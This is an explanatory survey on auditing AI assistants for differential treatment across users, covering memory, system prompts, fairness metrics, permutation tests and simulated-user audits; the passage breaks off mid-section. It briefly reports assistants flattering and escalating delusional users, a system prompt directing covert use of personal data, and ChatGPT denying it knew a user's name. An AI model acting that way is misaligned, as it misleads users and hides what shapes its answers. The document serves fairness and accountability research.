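# Auditing deployed AI assistants for differential treatment without exposing private conversations

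## Deployed assistants, their conversation records, and who might audit them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, and two people who ask the same thing often get different answers. Some of that variation is random, and some comes from what the product has stored or can infer about the person asking. An audience cue is anything that indicates who is asking, such as a name, a dialect, a stored memory, a location or a stated affiliation. Differential treatment occurs when an audience cue changes the answer to the same request. Auditing for it means measuring these changes across a whole population of users, which is difficult because the conversations that would show them are private.

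In one known case, ChatGPT took "ECE" to mean Early Childhood Education when the user's name was Ashley, and Electrical & Computer Engineering when it was Anthony. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* reported the example from research by OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a name as one of the subtle cues that can influence an answer.

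Neither user could have noticed the difference. Both readings of "ECE" are sensible, so Ashley has no reason to suspect that another answer exists unless she sees Anthony's screen. Even then, a single comparison would prove little, because language models generate text partly at random and can answer the same question from the same account differently the second time. Separating the effect of the name from random variation requires asking the question many times under each name while keeping everything else the same, and ordinary users don't do that.

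### From the model to the assistant

The provider is the company that runs an assistant and holds its conversation records. Most providers also sell software developers direct access to the underlying language model through an application programming interface (API). The developer's program sends text to the model and gets text back. Apart from what the user types, the model receives information about the user only if the developer adds it to that text. The assistant is the whole product that people use. Its software adds a good deal to a typed question before the model receives it, and audience cues can enter at nearly every stage.

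*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists the layers between a user and a reply. Near the top are the account's subscription tier, its feature switches and any experimental group to which the provider has assigned it. These divide users at least by what they pay and which country they are in. When OpenAI released a new memory system in June 2026, paying users in the US got it first, and free accounts and other countries were to follow over the coming weeks, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement.

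The next part is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the product's developer writes and the user normally never sees. In a simple example from *Position is Power* (2025), the system prompt includes an instruction to provide healthy recipes, and the user asks what to cook. A system prompt can matter for differential treatment even when every user gets the same one, because it can govern what the model does with personal information. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products. One directed the model to "subtly incorporate the user information into the responses without explanation", so users of that product would see no sign that personal data had shaped their answers.

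Users can write standing instructions, often called custom instructions, and may well include their job, faith or politics. User instructions rank lowest. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes a chain of command in which instructions from the model's developer and the company deploying it constrain whatever the user writes, and the user can't read or change those higher-ranking instructions.

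Memory probably now gives assistants more information about users than any other channel. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and may also use the name on the account. In one OpenAI demonstration, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, the model suggests a tour of the usual districts and food halls. With memory, it plans the trip around wildlife photography, air-conditioned breaks and restaurants with proper tables, because the user dislikes cramped solo seating.

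Nobody would call it unfair for an assistant to tailor its answers to a user's taste for photography, but it can tailor them to religion, illness and politics just as easily. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes research at MIT and Penn State on the conversations of 38 people, in which assistants mirrored users' political beliefs, even in the slant of a news update. The sample is small, and the magazine adds that no study had yet directly tested how personalization affects the presentation of news.

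Location can enter through memory or through the device's internet address. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* gives the example of a system that uses an English accent for a user whose internet address corresponds to London. It also raises the possibility that a system infers from someone's region that they are poor. Where the assistant searches the web, a cue can affect the answer before the model starts writing. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may use remembered details to formulate the search query, so two people with identical questions may get answers based on different web pages. The message itself also carries cues, through its dialect, its spelling and whatever the writer mentions in passing. The message is the only one of these channels that the bare model and the assistant automatically share.

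ChatGPT shows users some of this in a "Sources" list, which may appear below a reply and include the past chat or email that contributed to it. OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor.

Testing the model through the API skips all these layers and is cheaper and far easier to automate, but the results do not carry over to the chat page. Wang and colleagues sent identical test questions to seven systems from three providers, once through the API and once through the chat page, with memory and chat history switched off. The API answers were more accurate by 3.4 percentage points on average. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but worse in ChatGPT (90.8% against 93.9%), so an auditor relying on the API would have recommended the wrong model.

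The researchers also tried to reproduce the assistant by adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to their API requests. The average size of the gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they count gaps in either direction as positive, and they cover only five of the systems.) Outsiders cannot confirm that the API and the chat page run exactly the same version of a model, so a different model may account for part of the gap. Either way, API responses are a poor substitute for what users receive.

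There is also no fixed correction for the difference between an assistant's API and its chat page. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations in which a simulated user voiced conspiratorial or delusional ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed flattery, escalation and similar faults at nearly twice the intensity through the API as in the chat page. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. When the researchers tested the same API endpoint again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Auditors therefore have to examine the deployed assistant itself and record when they did so.

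### What the provider keeps

A provider's records contain much more than users' questions. For example, ChatGPT users can request a copy of their data, which contains every message and reply with its time, the model that produced each reply, the conversations they shared with others, and the ratings they gave. ChatGPT also keeps memories from chats, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

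In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what such memories contain, using the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, who had obtained copies under EU data protection law and donated them. Sixty-five of the histories contained memories, 2,050 in all. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request from the user. OpenAI says its early memory system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something, but only 84 memories in this sample followed such an instruction.

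The 96% figure depends on a keyword search, in which Dash and colleagues looked for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory" in the message that triggered each memory. The phrases they list are English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Only a great many missed requests would change the overall finding.

The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the legal definitions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and had it label the content of every memory. It found personal data, a broad category that includes a person's name, in 28% of memories. The narrower "special category", which includes health, religion and political opinions, applied to 7%. (CJR's article calls the 28% "sensitive", but the 7% is the closer match.) More than half of participants (54%) had at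 least one special-category memory, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information unless the user asks.

These labels are rough. On a sample of 100 memories, two of the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time on average. Agreement with the model was higher for psychological content, at 93%, and 52% of memories were labeled as containing it. Most of these entries record wishes and goals, but some are more revealing. One notes that the user has been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. Another records that the user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of limited money and access to doctors.

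The sample was mostly male, almost entirely American and European, and recruited through a single website. It also covers only the older system of separate notes. OpenAI's newer system works in the background, combining material from many conversations into a description of the user that it keeps updating, and is designed to depend less on explicit requests. There is little reason to expect the newer system to hold less. The conversations themselves certainly hold more than the notes did. When Dash and colleagues had other models write a memory for every message in the set, the share with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

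Some conversation data already reaches outside companies. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened a new account on each of 20 popular chatbot websites, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded everything the browser sent out. They then searched that traffic for the prompt, the address of the chat page and the account holder's name and email, including scrambled versions of each. Seventeen of the sites sent information to at least one outside company. Fifteen shared the conversation's address or identifier, which lets the recipient link other data to that chat but does not reveal its text. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable pieces of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what appears on a visitor's screen so that site owners can study how people use the page.

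When they used a site's private mode, the researchers found no conversation content or user identities going to outside companies. Their counts are more likely too low than too high, because they tested only one prompt per site and saw only the browser's traffic, while a provider can also pass on data from its own servers. Chatbot users therefore already have more readers, or potential readers, than they may realise, and giving an auditor the raw conversations would add another.

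### Three kinds of auditor

The provider can see the most, because it holds the conversations, memories and system prompt, knows which version of the model produced each reply, and can rerun any of it. It also has a stake in the result. Kirgis and colleagues point out that independent evaluators must accept OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage reports without being able to verify them. The same applies to a provider's report on its own fairness unless someone else can check it.

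A regulator initially sees no more of the system than any customer does. Where the law allows, it can demand documents, data and explanations, and penalise a provider that refuses. It still depends on the provider to produce the material, and on its own staff to know what to ask for.

Outside researchers at universities, newspapers or charities see replies to accounts they control and whatever users choose to give them. They can hold some of the layers fixed by using fresh accounts, a clean browser and one subscription tier, but they cannot see the experimental groups, the exact model version or the filtering on the provider's servers. Asking questions at scale is also hard. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in three hours to avoid burdening the sites or triggering their defences against bots, and they note that terms of service may forbid automated use. Lin and colleagues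 propose that companies submit system prompts to independent reviewers in confidence. This would partly reveal one hidden layer by showing reviewers the rules for handling personal information, but not how the assistant applies those rules to a particular person's memories.

The best evidence of differential treatment is in what assistants remember about real users. A researcher's new test account lacks the years of chats, connected email and passing remarks about an illness that real accounts contain. Only the provider's records show this history together with the questions people ask and the answers they get. Nobody outside the provider should read these records, even with names removed, because an employer, a diagnosis and a home town in the same conversation can identify a person.

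Several methods aim to gather evidence without showing the records to outsiders, or without using the records at all. Auditors can create simulated users, also called sock puppets, which are test accounts or scripted personas that differ only in the audience cue. Volunteers can put set questions to their own assistants, or export their conversations and donate them to researchers. A provider can carry out a replay, sending a real user's stored message to the model again with only the cue changed, and can use a second language model to judge the answers so that no employee has to read them. It can also publish its statistics under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published figures, which usually means adding random noise. Secure aggregation, a form of cryptography, can reveal a total while hiding each contribution to it, and a trusted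 execution environment, a sealed area of a processor, can analyse data that the machine's operator cannot see. The law can also require a provider to give data to people it did not choose.

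## What counts as differential treatment

People use the word "bias" for both differential treatment and the gap between the answers that two groups of real users receive. An audit can measure both, and either can be zero while the other is large.

### Two quantities

Take a single request, such as a question about mixing ibuprofen with another medicine. Call it x, and let a1 and a0 be two versions of an audience cue, for example two names on the account. The auditor gives every answer a score, which might be 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Because of random variation, what counts is the expected score, meaning the average over a great many attempts. The effect of the cue on this request is then

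effect(x) = expected score for x under a1 − expected score for x under a0

Differential treatment is the average of effect(x) over the requests people actually make. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI research that produced the "ECE" example, measures stereotyping this way by taking requests from real ChatGPT prompts and changing the user's name. The average is a causal measure of whether the same person would have received a different answer if the assistant had taken them for somebody else.

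The group gap is the average score over all of one group's requests minus the average over all of another group's. Both the requests and the cues can differ between the groups.

Suppose an assistant refuses 1% of coding questions and 6% of medical questions, whoever asks. In group 1, 80% of questions are about coding and 20% about medicine. In group 2 it is the other way round. The overall refusal rates are

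Group 1: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%

Group 2: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%

The 3-point gap is not differential treatment, because nobody would get a different answer by switching groups.

Now suppose the assistant becomes more lenient with group 2 and refuses only 2.25% of its medical questions. Group 2's overall refusal rate falls to 2% and the gap disappears. But a member of group 1 who asks a medical question is now more than twice as likely to be refused as a member of group 2 who asks the same thing.

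| Refusal rate | Group 1 | Group 2, equal treatment | Group 2, lenient treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Medical questions | 6% | 6% | 2.25% |
| All questions | 2% | 5% | 2% |

An auditor who saw only the bottom row would suspect the wrong assistant.

Demographers have long split such gaps into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates. In the lenient case, the mix of topics adds 3 points to group 2's refusal rate and the leniency subtracts 3. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) gives a more general treatment, which separates what group membership causes from what is only associated with it. The causal part includes a direct effect and indirect effects that pass through other factors. If belonging to group 2 leads people to ask about medicine, then membership causes extra refusals indirectly, through the topic. Differential treatment is only the direct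 effect, measured with the request held fixed.

The gap between groups still matters because it shows which group the assistant's caution affects more. In the equal-treatment case, 5% of group 2's questions go unanswered, and a 6% refusal rate for medicine may be too high.

The causal average also has a weakness, because it depends on whose requests are averaged. In the lenient case, the effect is zero for coding and 3.75 points for medicine. The average effect is 0.75 points over group 1's requests and 3 points over group 2's. Both figures are correct, so an auditor has to state which population of requests was used.

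Effects in opposite directions can also cancel in an average. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X and changed the age, gender or location that the platform could see, while the behaviour behind each account followed the same script. Averaged over the 14 personas, these changes had almost no effect on the feed. Within single personas, significant effects appeared about twice as often as expected by chance, some upwards and some downwards. Effects on a chatbot's answers can cancel in the same way, so an average near zero is weak evidence of equal treatment.

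### Allowing for chance

Suppose ChatGPT interpreted "ECE" as education half the time and as engineering half the time, whether the user was named Ashley or Anthony. The treatment would be identical, but an auditor who asked once under each name would have a 25% chance of getting education for Ashley and engineering for Anthony, and might report a stereotype. The reverse would be equally likely. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero when the name makes no difference.

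An audit needs many requests as well as many answers to each, because an effect can be real for one wording and absent for another. The original prompt asked for "5" projects, and changing "5" to "some" made the spread of answers the same for both names.

Refusals are easy to count, but open-ended answers rarely match word for word, even when they give the same advice. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test for such text. The auditor collects a batch of answers under each cue and uses software to score how similar pairs of answers are in meaning. Scores within the first batch show how much the assistant's answers vary when the cue stays the same, and scores between the batches show how much they differ when the cue changes. The auditor measures the distance between these two sets of scores, then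 repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random batches and measures the distance again. If the cue had no effect, the original distance would rarely be larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, so a distance that large is evidence that the cue changes the answers.

The test can find only differences that the similarity score captures. Two answers that suggest different salaries in nearly the same words might score as almost identical.

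An audit must also be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, an auditor needs about 440 answers under each cue for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between refusal rates of 6% and 2.25%. Testing many cues and scores can produce false findings, because on average one test in twenty will cross that threshold when there is no real difference. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing the scores before looking at the data, so that auditors don't report only the significant ones.

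### What an auditor can score

An audit needs separate scores for refusal and tone, because an assistant can answer every user and still vary its tone between them. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) put 30 career questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, each preceded by one of eight self-descriptions such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", with younger men, and Llama's answers differed in how positive they sounded. The study collected only one answer per combination, so its result concerns averages over the 30 questions and establishes little about any one of them.

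Scoring an assistant's consistency across groups, unlike scoring its accuracy, doesn't require knowing the right answer. If an assistant answers "yes" to a factual question more often for one group than for another, it must be wrong more often for one of them, even if the auditor can't tell which. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used this approach on two models, Llama3 and Qwen3. It took 8,011 real conversations by 1,396 people whose demographics were on record, and added the same final question to each. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. In some of these fields, the answers for Black and White users, or for women and men, differed significantly on more than half the questions.

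Kearney and colleagues call this sensitivity and distinguish it from bias, which is a shift in the same direction across a set of questions. They also found bias. The models were less likely to tell older people to see a doctor about the same symptoms. They also gave older people more answers that fit a conservative view on political facts, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. They suggested lower salaries to non-White users, though the largest salary difference for any group was only a little over $400.

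The sensitivity figures for medicine and law probably overstate how sensitive the models are on ordinary questions, because each model was tested on the questions it was least certain about. The figures also don't show which part of the earlier conversation mattered. It may have been the writing style, the subject, or an explicit statement of who the user was.

To detect stereotypes, the auditor has to read two answers side by side. Advising Mary to become a nurse seems unobjectionable until the auditor learns that the assistant suggested John become a doctor when he asked the same question. Scoring the quality of each answer separately would miss this difference. Recommendations, such as films or credit cards, are easier to check because the auditor can turn them into lists and compare how often each item appears.

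### Hard cases

A measured difference may be benign or harmful, and it may or may not be disclosed. It is benign if the user loses nothing by it and would probably want it. It is harmful if it leaves the user with a less accurate, less useful or demeaning answer, or with a worse option. It is disclosed if the user can find out that it happens and why. Disclosure is separate from harm, because a provider can announce a harmful practice and plenty of benign tailoring happens without notice.

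An assistant that deliberately withholds sexual content from a thirteen-year-old is treating that user differently under the definition, though few people would object if the rule is public. But when the assistant has to guess a user's age, an adult who writes like a teenager may get the restricted version without knowing it, so the audit should also assess how the restriction affects adults.

Simpler wording for a weak reader is harder to judge. Abeliuk and colleagues include simpler vocabulary among the signs of differential treatment, but the reader may be unable to use the answer without it. The sensible check is to list the points that a good answer must contain, such as a warning about dosage, and see whether the simpler version includes them all. It isn't safe to assume that it does. Eloundou and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 answered less accurately when the user's profile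 indicated weaker English or less education.

Some cues about a user are also relevant to the advice they need. In an example from Abeliuk and colleagues, a user who mentions being "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm" reveals high status, but also a line of work that may be a legitimate reason to change the advice. To separate the two, an auditor would have to vary the person's rank while keeping the profession the same.

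If a user writes "make the conservative case for this tax", the political slant is part of the request, which the definition holds fixed, so it doesn't count as differential treatment. A preference in the user's standing instructions is an audience cue, but one the user chose, whereas the older people in Kearney's data had not necessarily chosen theirs. However, a user who asks for conservative commentary has not asked for different facts about, for example, the weather.

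### What users want and what they get

Most people would accept different haircut suggestions for men and women, but fewer would accept different credit card suggestions. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, compared what people want from assistants with what they receive, in two studies of Americans in spring 2025. Black women, Black men, White women and White men each made up a quarter of the participants.

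The first study surveyed 1,200 people about 60 everyday questions. They wanted personalized answers most often for "What should I make for dinner tonight?" (66%) and least often for questions about Python code (21%). Race and gender played a smaller part. Black respondents wanted answers to consider race on 16.7% of questions, compared with 11.1% for White respondents. Women wanted answers to consider gender on 23.0% of questions, compared with 19.9% for men. *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the same research, reports that only 14 participants mentioned demographics when they wrote their own instructions about what to personalize.

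In the second study, 800 people pasted 13 set questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, with personalization switched on, and sent back the answers. The answers varied more than people wanted on most topics, but less than they wanted on food and dating apps. For example, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican cuisine to 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian to four.

The study measured variation as the share of a person's recommendations that fell outside the five most common. This measure can't distinguish tailoring from chance, since two identical accounts could get different films on the same day. The study may therefore overstate how much the assistants personalize.

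The comparison between groups does allow for chance, using a shuffling test much like the one described above. Most of the 22 preregistered comparisons showed no significant difference. Made-up personas on the same systems produced far larger differences. Both assistants recommended different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods, and there is preliminary evidence that it showed men cards with slightly higher annual fees and areas with slightly higher incomes. US law restricts how advertisers can target housing and credit offers by gender, but Wang, Beeghly and colleagues consider it unclear how those rules apply to chatbots.

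In the credit card study, men's and women's accounts received different answers to the same question, so the mix of topics can't explain the result. But the study doesn't show whether this was differential treatment by gender, because the accounts differed in other ways too. If Gemini suggested more expensive cards to people whose history pointed to a higher salary, for example, changing only the gender would not have changed the answers. Finding out which cue was responsible would require changing one cue at a time.

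The haircut difference is easier to accept because gender is relevant to the request for most people. The user can also see immediately if the assistant has guessed wrong, whereas a user shown a list of credit cards cannot tell which ones are missing.

### When the cue is in the wording

In a dialect audit, the wording of the request is itself the cue, so the auditor has to change the words while keeping the meaning the same. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, start from the principle that an assistant should give equally good answers to requests that mean the same thing. In their procedure, the auditor chooses a chatbot, collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, sends every version to the chatbot, and grades the answers.

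It is hard to rewrite a text in another dialect without changing anything else. Earlier research on dialect paired tweets in African American English with crowdworkers' versions in "standard" English. Harvey and colleagues found that in more than 10% of these pairs, the original contained more common swear words than the rewrite, so a model that reacted badly to the original might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. Harvey and colleagues instead used a rule-based program built on linguists' records of the grammar of 51 varieties of English.

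Researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts in six varieties of English, some with typing errors added. Rufus gave wrong answers significantly more often to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. When a question about a specific product left out the verb, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 25 of 36 wrong (69%) because it searched for other products. When the question included the verb ("Is this jacket machine washable?"), it got 6 of 108 wrong (6%).

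The evidence comes from text generated by a program, and real speakers of these dialects may write to a shopping assistant quite differently. Many of the program's Chicano English prompts were also identical to the originals. Still, the failure over the missing verb is so large that it hardly depends on these details. It also shows that an assistant can serve a group worse without inferring anything about who is asking.

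### Is an undisclosed difference suspect?

One view is that any difference the user doesn't know about should count against the provider, because users can't object to what they can't see. Users often don't know what an assistant has stored about them. In the study by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, 68% of ChatGPT users did not know that its store of memories existed. Asking the assistant doesn't help much either, because ChatGPT denied knowing the user's name in 39% of cases where the user had supplied it. Assistants also guess badly about who their users are. Of 60 people to whom ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app mainly for queer men, two identified as queer men. Eloundou and colleagues similarly argue that names are an unreliable guide to a person's demographics and so a poor reason to change an answer.

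Identical answers can still favor some users. If an assistant recommends Italian food to everyone, the advice suits some people better than others. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) points out that "discriminate" can mean to tell apart or to treat unjustly, and that researchers often confuse the two. It reviews 37 fairness tests for language models and finds that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. But the US military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may prefer Jewish candidates for some posts, so a model that ignores such differences gives wrong answers. The paper's own 16,000 test questions concern what models know about groups, not how assistants treat users, so they support the general case for recognizing differences more than any particular way of tailoring answers to users.

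Uniform treatment does not always reflect careful judgement, either. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Ten models did better when they had to identify the relevant differences before deciding what was fair.

The opposing view is that good service requires adaptation, as it does from a doctor or a teacher, and the survey shows that many people want it. But an adjustment that helps a group on average can fail a member who differs from that average. The people most likely to want personalization also worry about it most. On a scale from 0 to 10, Black respondents rated their worry about stereotyped answers at 6.4, against 3.6 for White respondents, and their worry about generic answers at 6.2, against 4.8. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues call this a double bind because personalization exposes these users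 to direct discrimination, while switching it off leaves them with answers that suit other people better, which is indirect discrimination.

Adapting to what a person has said, rather than to what their group suggests, avoids part of the problem. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, what users brought to the conversation changed Character.AI's and Replika's responses more than who they were. But this kind of adaptation can also go wrong. In the same audit, when users described trouble in their lives, GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions of those at high psychological risk, the users one would most want it to ask. This finding is tentative because some of the subgroups were small.

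An undisclosed difference in treatment is a good reason to investigate. The case for demanding an explanation is strongest when the stakes are high and the cue behind the difference is irrelevant to the request. Credit card suggestions that vary by gender meet both conditions, unlike dinner suggestions that reflect a user's stated tastes, which meet neither.

### Intended, learned and accidental differences

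The right remedy depends on how a difference arose. Some differences are intended, such as a restriction the provider wrote for minors, and changing the rule removes them. Others are learned, as when Llama3 and Qwen3 suggest lower salaries to non-White users, presumably not because anyone wrote a rule but most likely because of the text they were trained on. Removing a learned difference takes further training and then another audit to see whether it worked. Rufus's trouble with missing verbs looks like an accidental failure to parse a common sentence pattern, and Harvey and colleagues expect that training Rufus on such patterns could greatly improve its answers.

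Answers alone rarely reveal the origin of a difference in treatment. A low salary suggestion looks the same whether it comes from a rule or from training data. The provider can switch off one component at a time and run the questions again. Outsiders can try to do the same with a copy of the product. Harvey and colleagues built a copy of Amazon's Rufus from a different model and a system prompt that they found online and could not verify. The copy agreed with the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether an answer expressed uncertainty, but it had no access to Amazon's product pages, so it could not help explain the wrong answers about the jacket.

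## Simulated users, from search engines to assistants

An outsider can test an audience cue by inventing two users who differ only in that cue and asking the same questions as each of them. Social scientists first used this method on employers, sending job applications that differed only in a detail such as the applicant's race. Among early online audits, search engines got the most attention. Of the 62 audits of public algorithms that Bandy (2021) reviewed in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, 25 concerned search, about twice as many as advertising. The search audits produced most of the controls that a simulated user needs, although several have to change for assistants.

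### Matched accounts on Google

Google has personalized search results for all its users since 2009 but has not explained in detail how. In the autumn of 2012, Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues ran the experiments they published as *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013). To test gender, they opened four new Google accounts: one male, one "other", and two identical female accounts. Every account searched for the same 120 phrases once a day for a week.

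Identical accounts can receive different results for reasons unrelated to their owners, and most of the design was meant to prevent those differences. Google keeps updating its index, so all the accounts ran each search at the same moment. Its data centres can hold slightly different copies of the index, so the researchers sent every search to one Google IP address. Google also adds local results based on the user's IP address, so the accounts used neighbouring addresses. One search can also affect the next. After a search for "hawaii", a search for "urban outfitters" from Boston brought up results about the clothing chain in Hawaii. The researchers varied the gap between searches, found that this effect vanished after ten minutes, and had their accounts wait eleven.

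Some noise remains whatever the auditor does, for example because Google tries out changes on some users and not others. The duplicate female account measures it. Any difference between the two female accounts must be noise, so the effect of gender is

difference between the male and female accounts − difference between the two female accounts

The researchers measured the difference between two lists of results in two ways. The Jaccard index is the number of results that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one list into the other. If one account gets pages a, b and c and the other gets c and b, the Jaccard index is 2/3 and the edit distance is 2.

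Gender, age, browser and operating system made no difference beyond the noise. Location did, and lists from different US states typically differed by one result. Logging in changed the order of the results. The team then gave some accounts a history. Twenty of them each imitated a demographic group, such as people earning over $150,000, by searching for websites popular with that group before running the test searches. In further rounds, the accounts also clicked on the results or browsed the sites. None of this changed the results of their test searches.

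The results were different with real accounts. The team recruited 200 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and ran 80 searches from each person's browser while running the same searches from two fresh accounts. After allowing for the difference between the fresh accounts, it found personalization in 11.7% of the real users' results. The true share was probably higher, because the team had to use an unencrypted connection, and Google switched off some personalization on those. Much of the personalization was based on location. All the searches reached Google from the same internet address, yet people saw shops near their own homes, so their accounts must have held information that the invented ones lacked.

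Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) extended the work to Microsoft's Bing, where personalization affected 15.8% of results for 100 real users. Among simulated accounts, only logging in and location affected results, as before. These measurements are more than a decade old, but the contrast between real and simulated accounts still matters to auditors because finding no effect in a week-old account is weak evidence about an account with years of use.

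### Partisan search results

Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) kept the idea of a twin but used real people. For *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, they recruited 187 Americans in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and asked them to install a browser extension that ran each search simultaneously in a normal window and an incognito window. The incognito window withheld the user's cookies and so served as the control. The 15,337 searches started from terms such as "Donald Trump", "republican" and "China" and included Google's suggestions for completing them.

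Personalization was fairly low. It was 19.3% higher for people logged in to Google, but it did not differ significantly among Democrats, Republicans and others over the whole period.

Even if Google personalized results to the same degree for both parties' supporters, each group could still be getting links that suited its views. To test for this, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues gave each website a partisan score in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), based on the mix of registered Republicans and Democrats who shared links to it on Twitter. They found little evidence of a "filter bubble", in which people see mainly what they already believe.

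The same research group later collected far more data, which Northeastern University reports as 102,114 search results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020. Party affiliation had a small, inconsistent relationship with the partisan news that Google showed people, and a more consistent one with the links they chose to follow. An assistant gives users less choice because it usually returns one answer instead of ten links.

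### What changes with an assistant

Identical Google accounts mostly got the same search results, so auditors could estimate the noise with a single duplicate account. ChatGPT will hardly ever give two identical accounts the same paragraph, so auditors have to compare batches of answers instead of single ones.

Auditors of search engines waited eleven minutes between queries to avoid carry-over, the effect of one query on the results of the next. In a conversation with an assistant, earlier messages affect later answers by design, so an auditor can deliver the cue naturally by having a simulated user mention their job or politics in passing and ask the test question later. The auditor can write every message in advance, which keeps the wording the same for all users, but the user then can't respond to what the assistant writes. Alternatively, a second language model can play the user and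 improvise. This is more natural, but no two conversations are alike, and users with different characters may end up asking for different things.

Memory adds a cue that the auditor controls only indirectly. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test with three new ChatGPT accounts. Two had memory switched on, and the researchers told ChatGPT in one that the user held Republican views and in the other that the user held Democratic views. The third had memory off and was used for questions with no persona and for personas written into the custom instructions. The accounts had to be new because ChatGPT decides what to remember by an undisclosed method, and earlier chats might have affected its memory. But each remembered persona had only one account. If OpenAI had placed one of those accounts in an experimental group, any resulting difference in its answers would have looked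 like an effect of the user's politics.

### Scores and shuffles

An auditor can turn free text into numbers by counting a word such as "no", by asking the assistant for a number, or by using a model judge, which is a language model that scores answers. Software can also convert each text into a long list of numbers and calculate how closely two lists align, a measure called cosine similarity. Cosine similarity reflects a text's topic better than its position, so a reply that rebuts a user's argument can score as very similar to it.

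Once the answers have scores, a permutation test, the shuffling method described earlier, can show whether two batches differ by more than they would by chance. Suppose an auditor uses two personas, with four separate conversations each, to ask an assistant how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that an election was secure.

| Persona | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 93, 94, 95, 96 | 94.5 |
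| Conservative | 88, 90, 91, 92 | 90.25 |

The averages differ by 4.25. If the persona made no difference, every way of dividing the eight scores into four labeled "liberal" and four labeled "conservative" would be equally likely. There are 70 such divisions. Only two of them, the real one and the same one with the labels swapped, produce a difference as large as 4.25. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone, is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%.

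With three conversations per persona, there would be only 20 divisions, so the p-value could never fall below 10%, however different the answers were. With a hundred per persona, there are too many divisions to list, so software tries a few thousand at random.

The auditor must shuffle whole conversations, because answers from the same conversation share a history and are not independent evidence. For the same reason, if the cue is a property of the account, the auditor must shuffle accounts, which requires more than one account per cue.

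### Political personas

The largest of these experiments, reported in Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), used a fixed script for 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. The simulated user reveals a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asks a political question, and then twice requests a straight answer. At the end, the system has to estimate the user's ideology on a scale from 0 to 10. Two model judges from different developers scored the answers, and Timoneda checked their scores against human coding.

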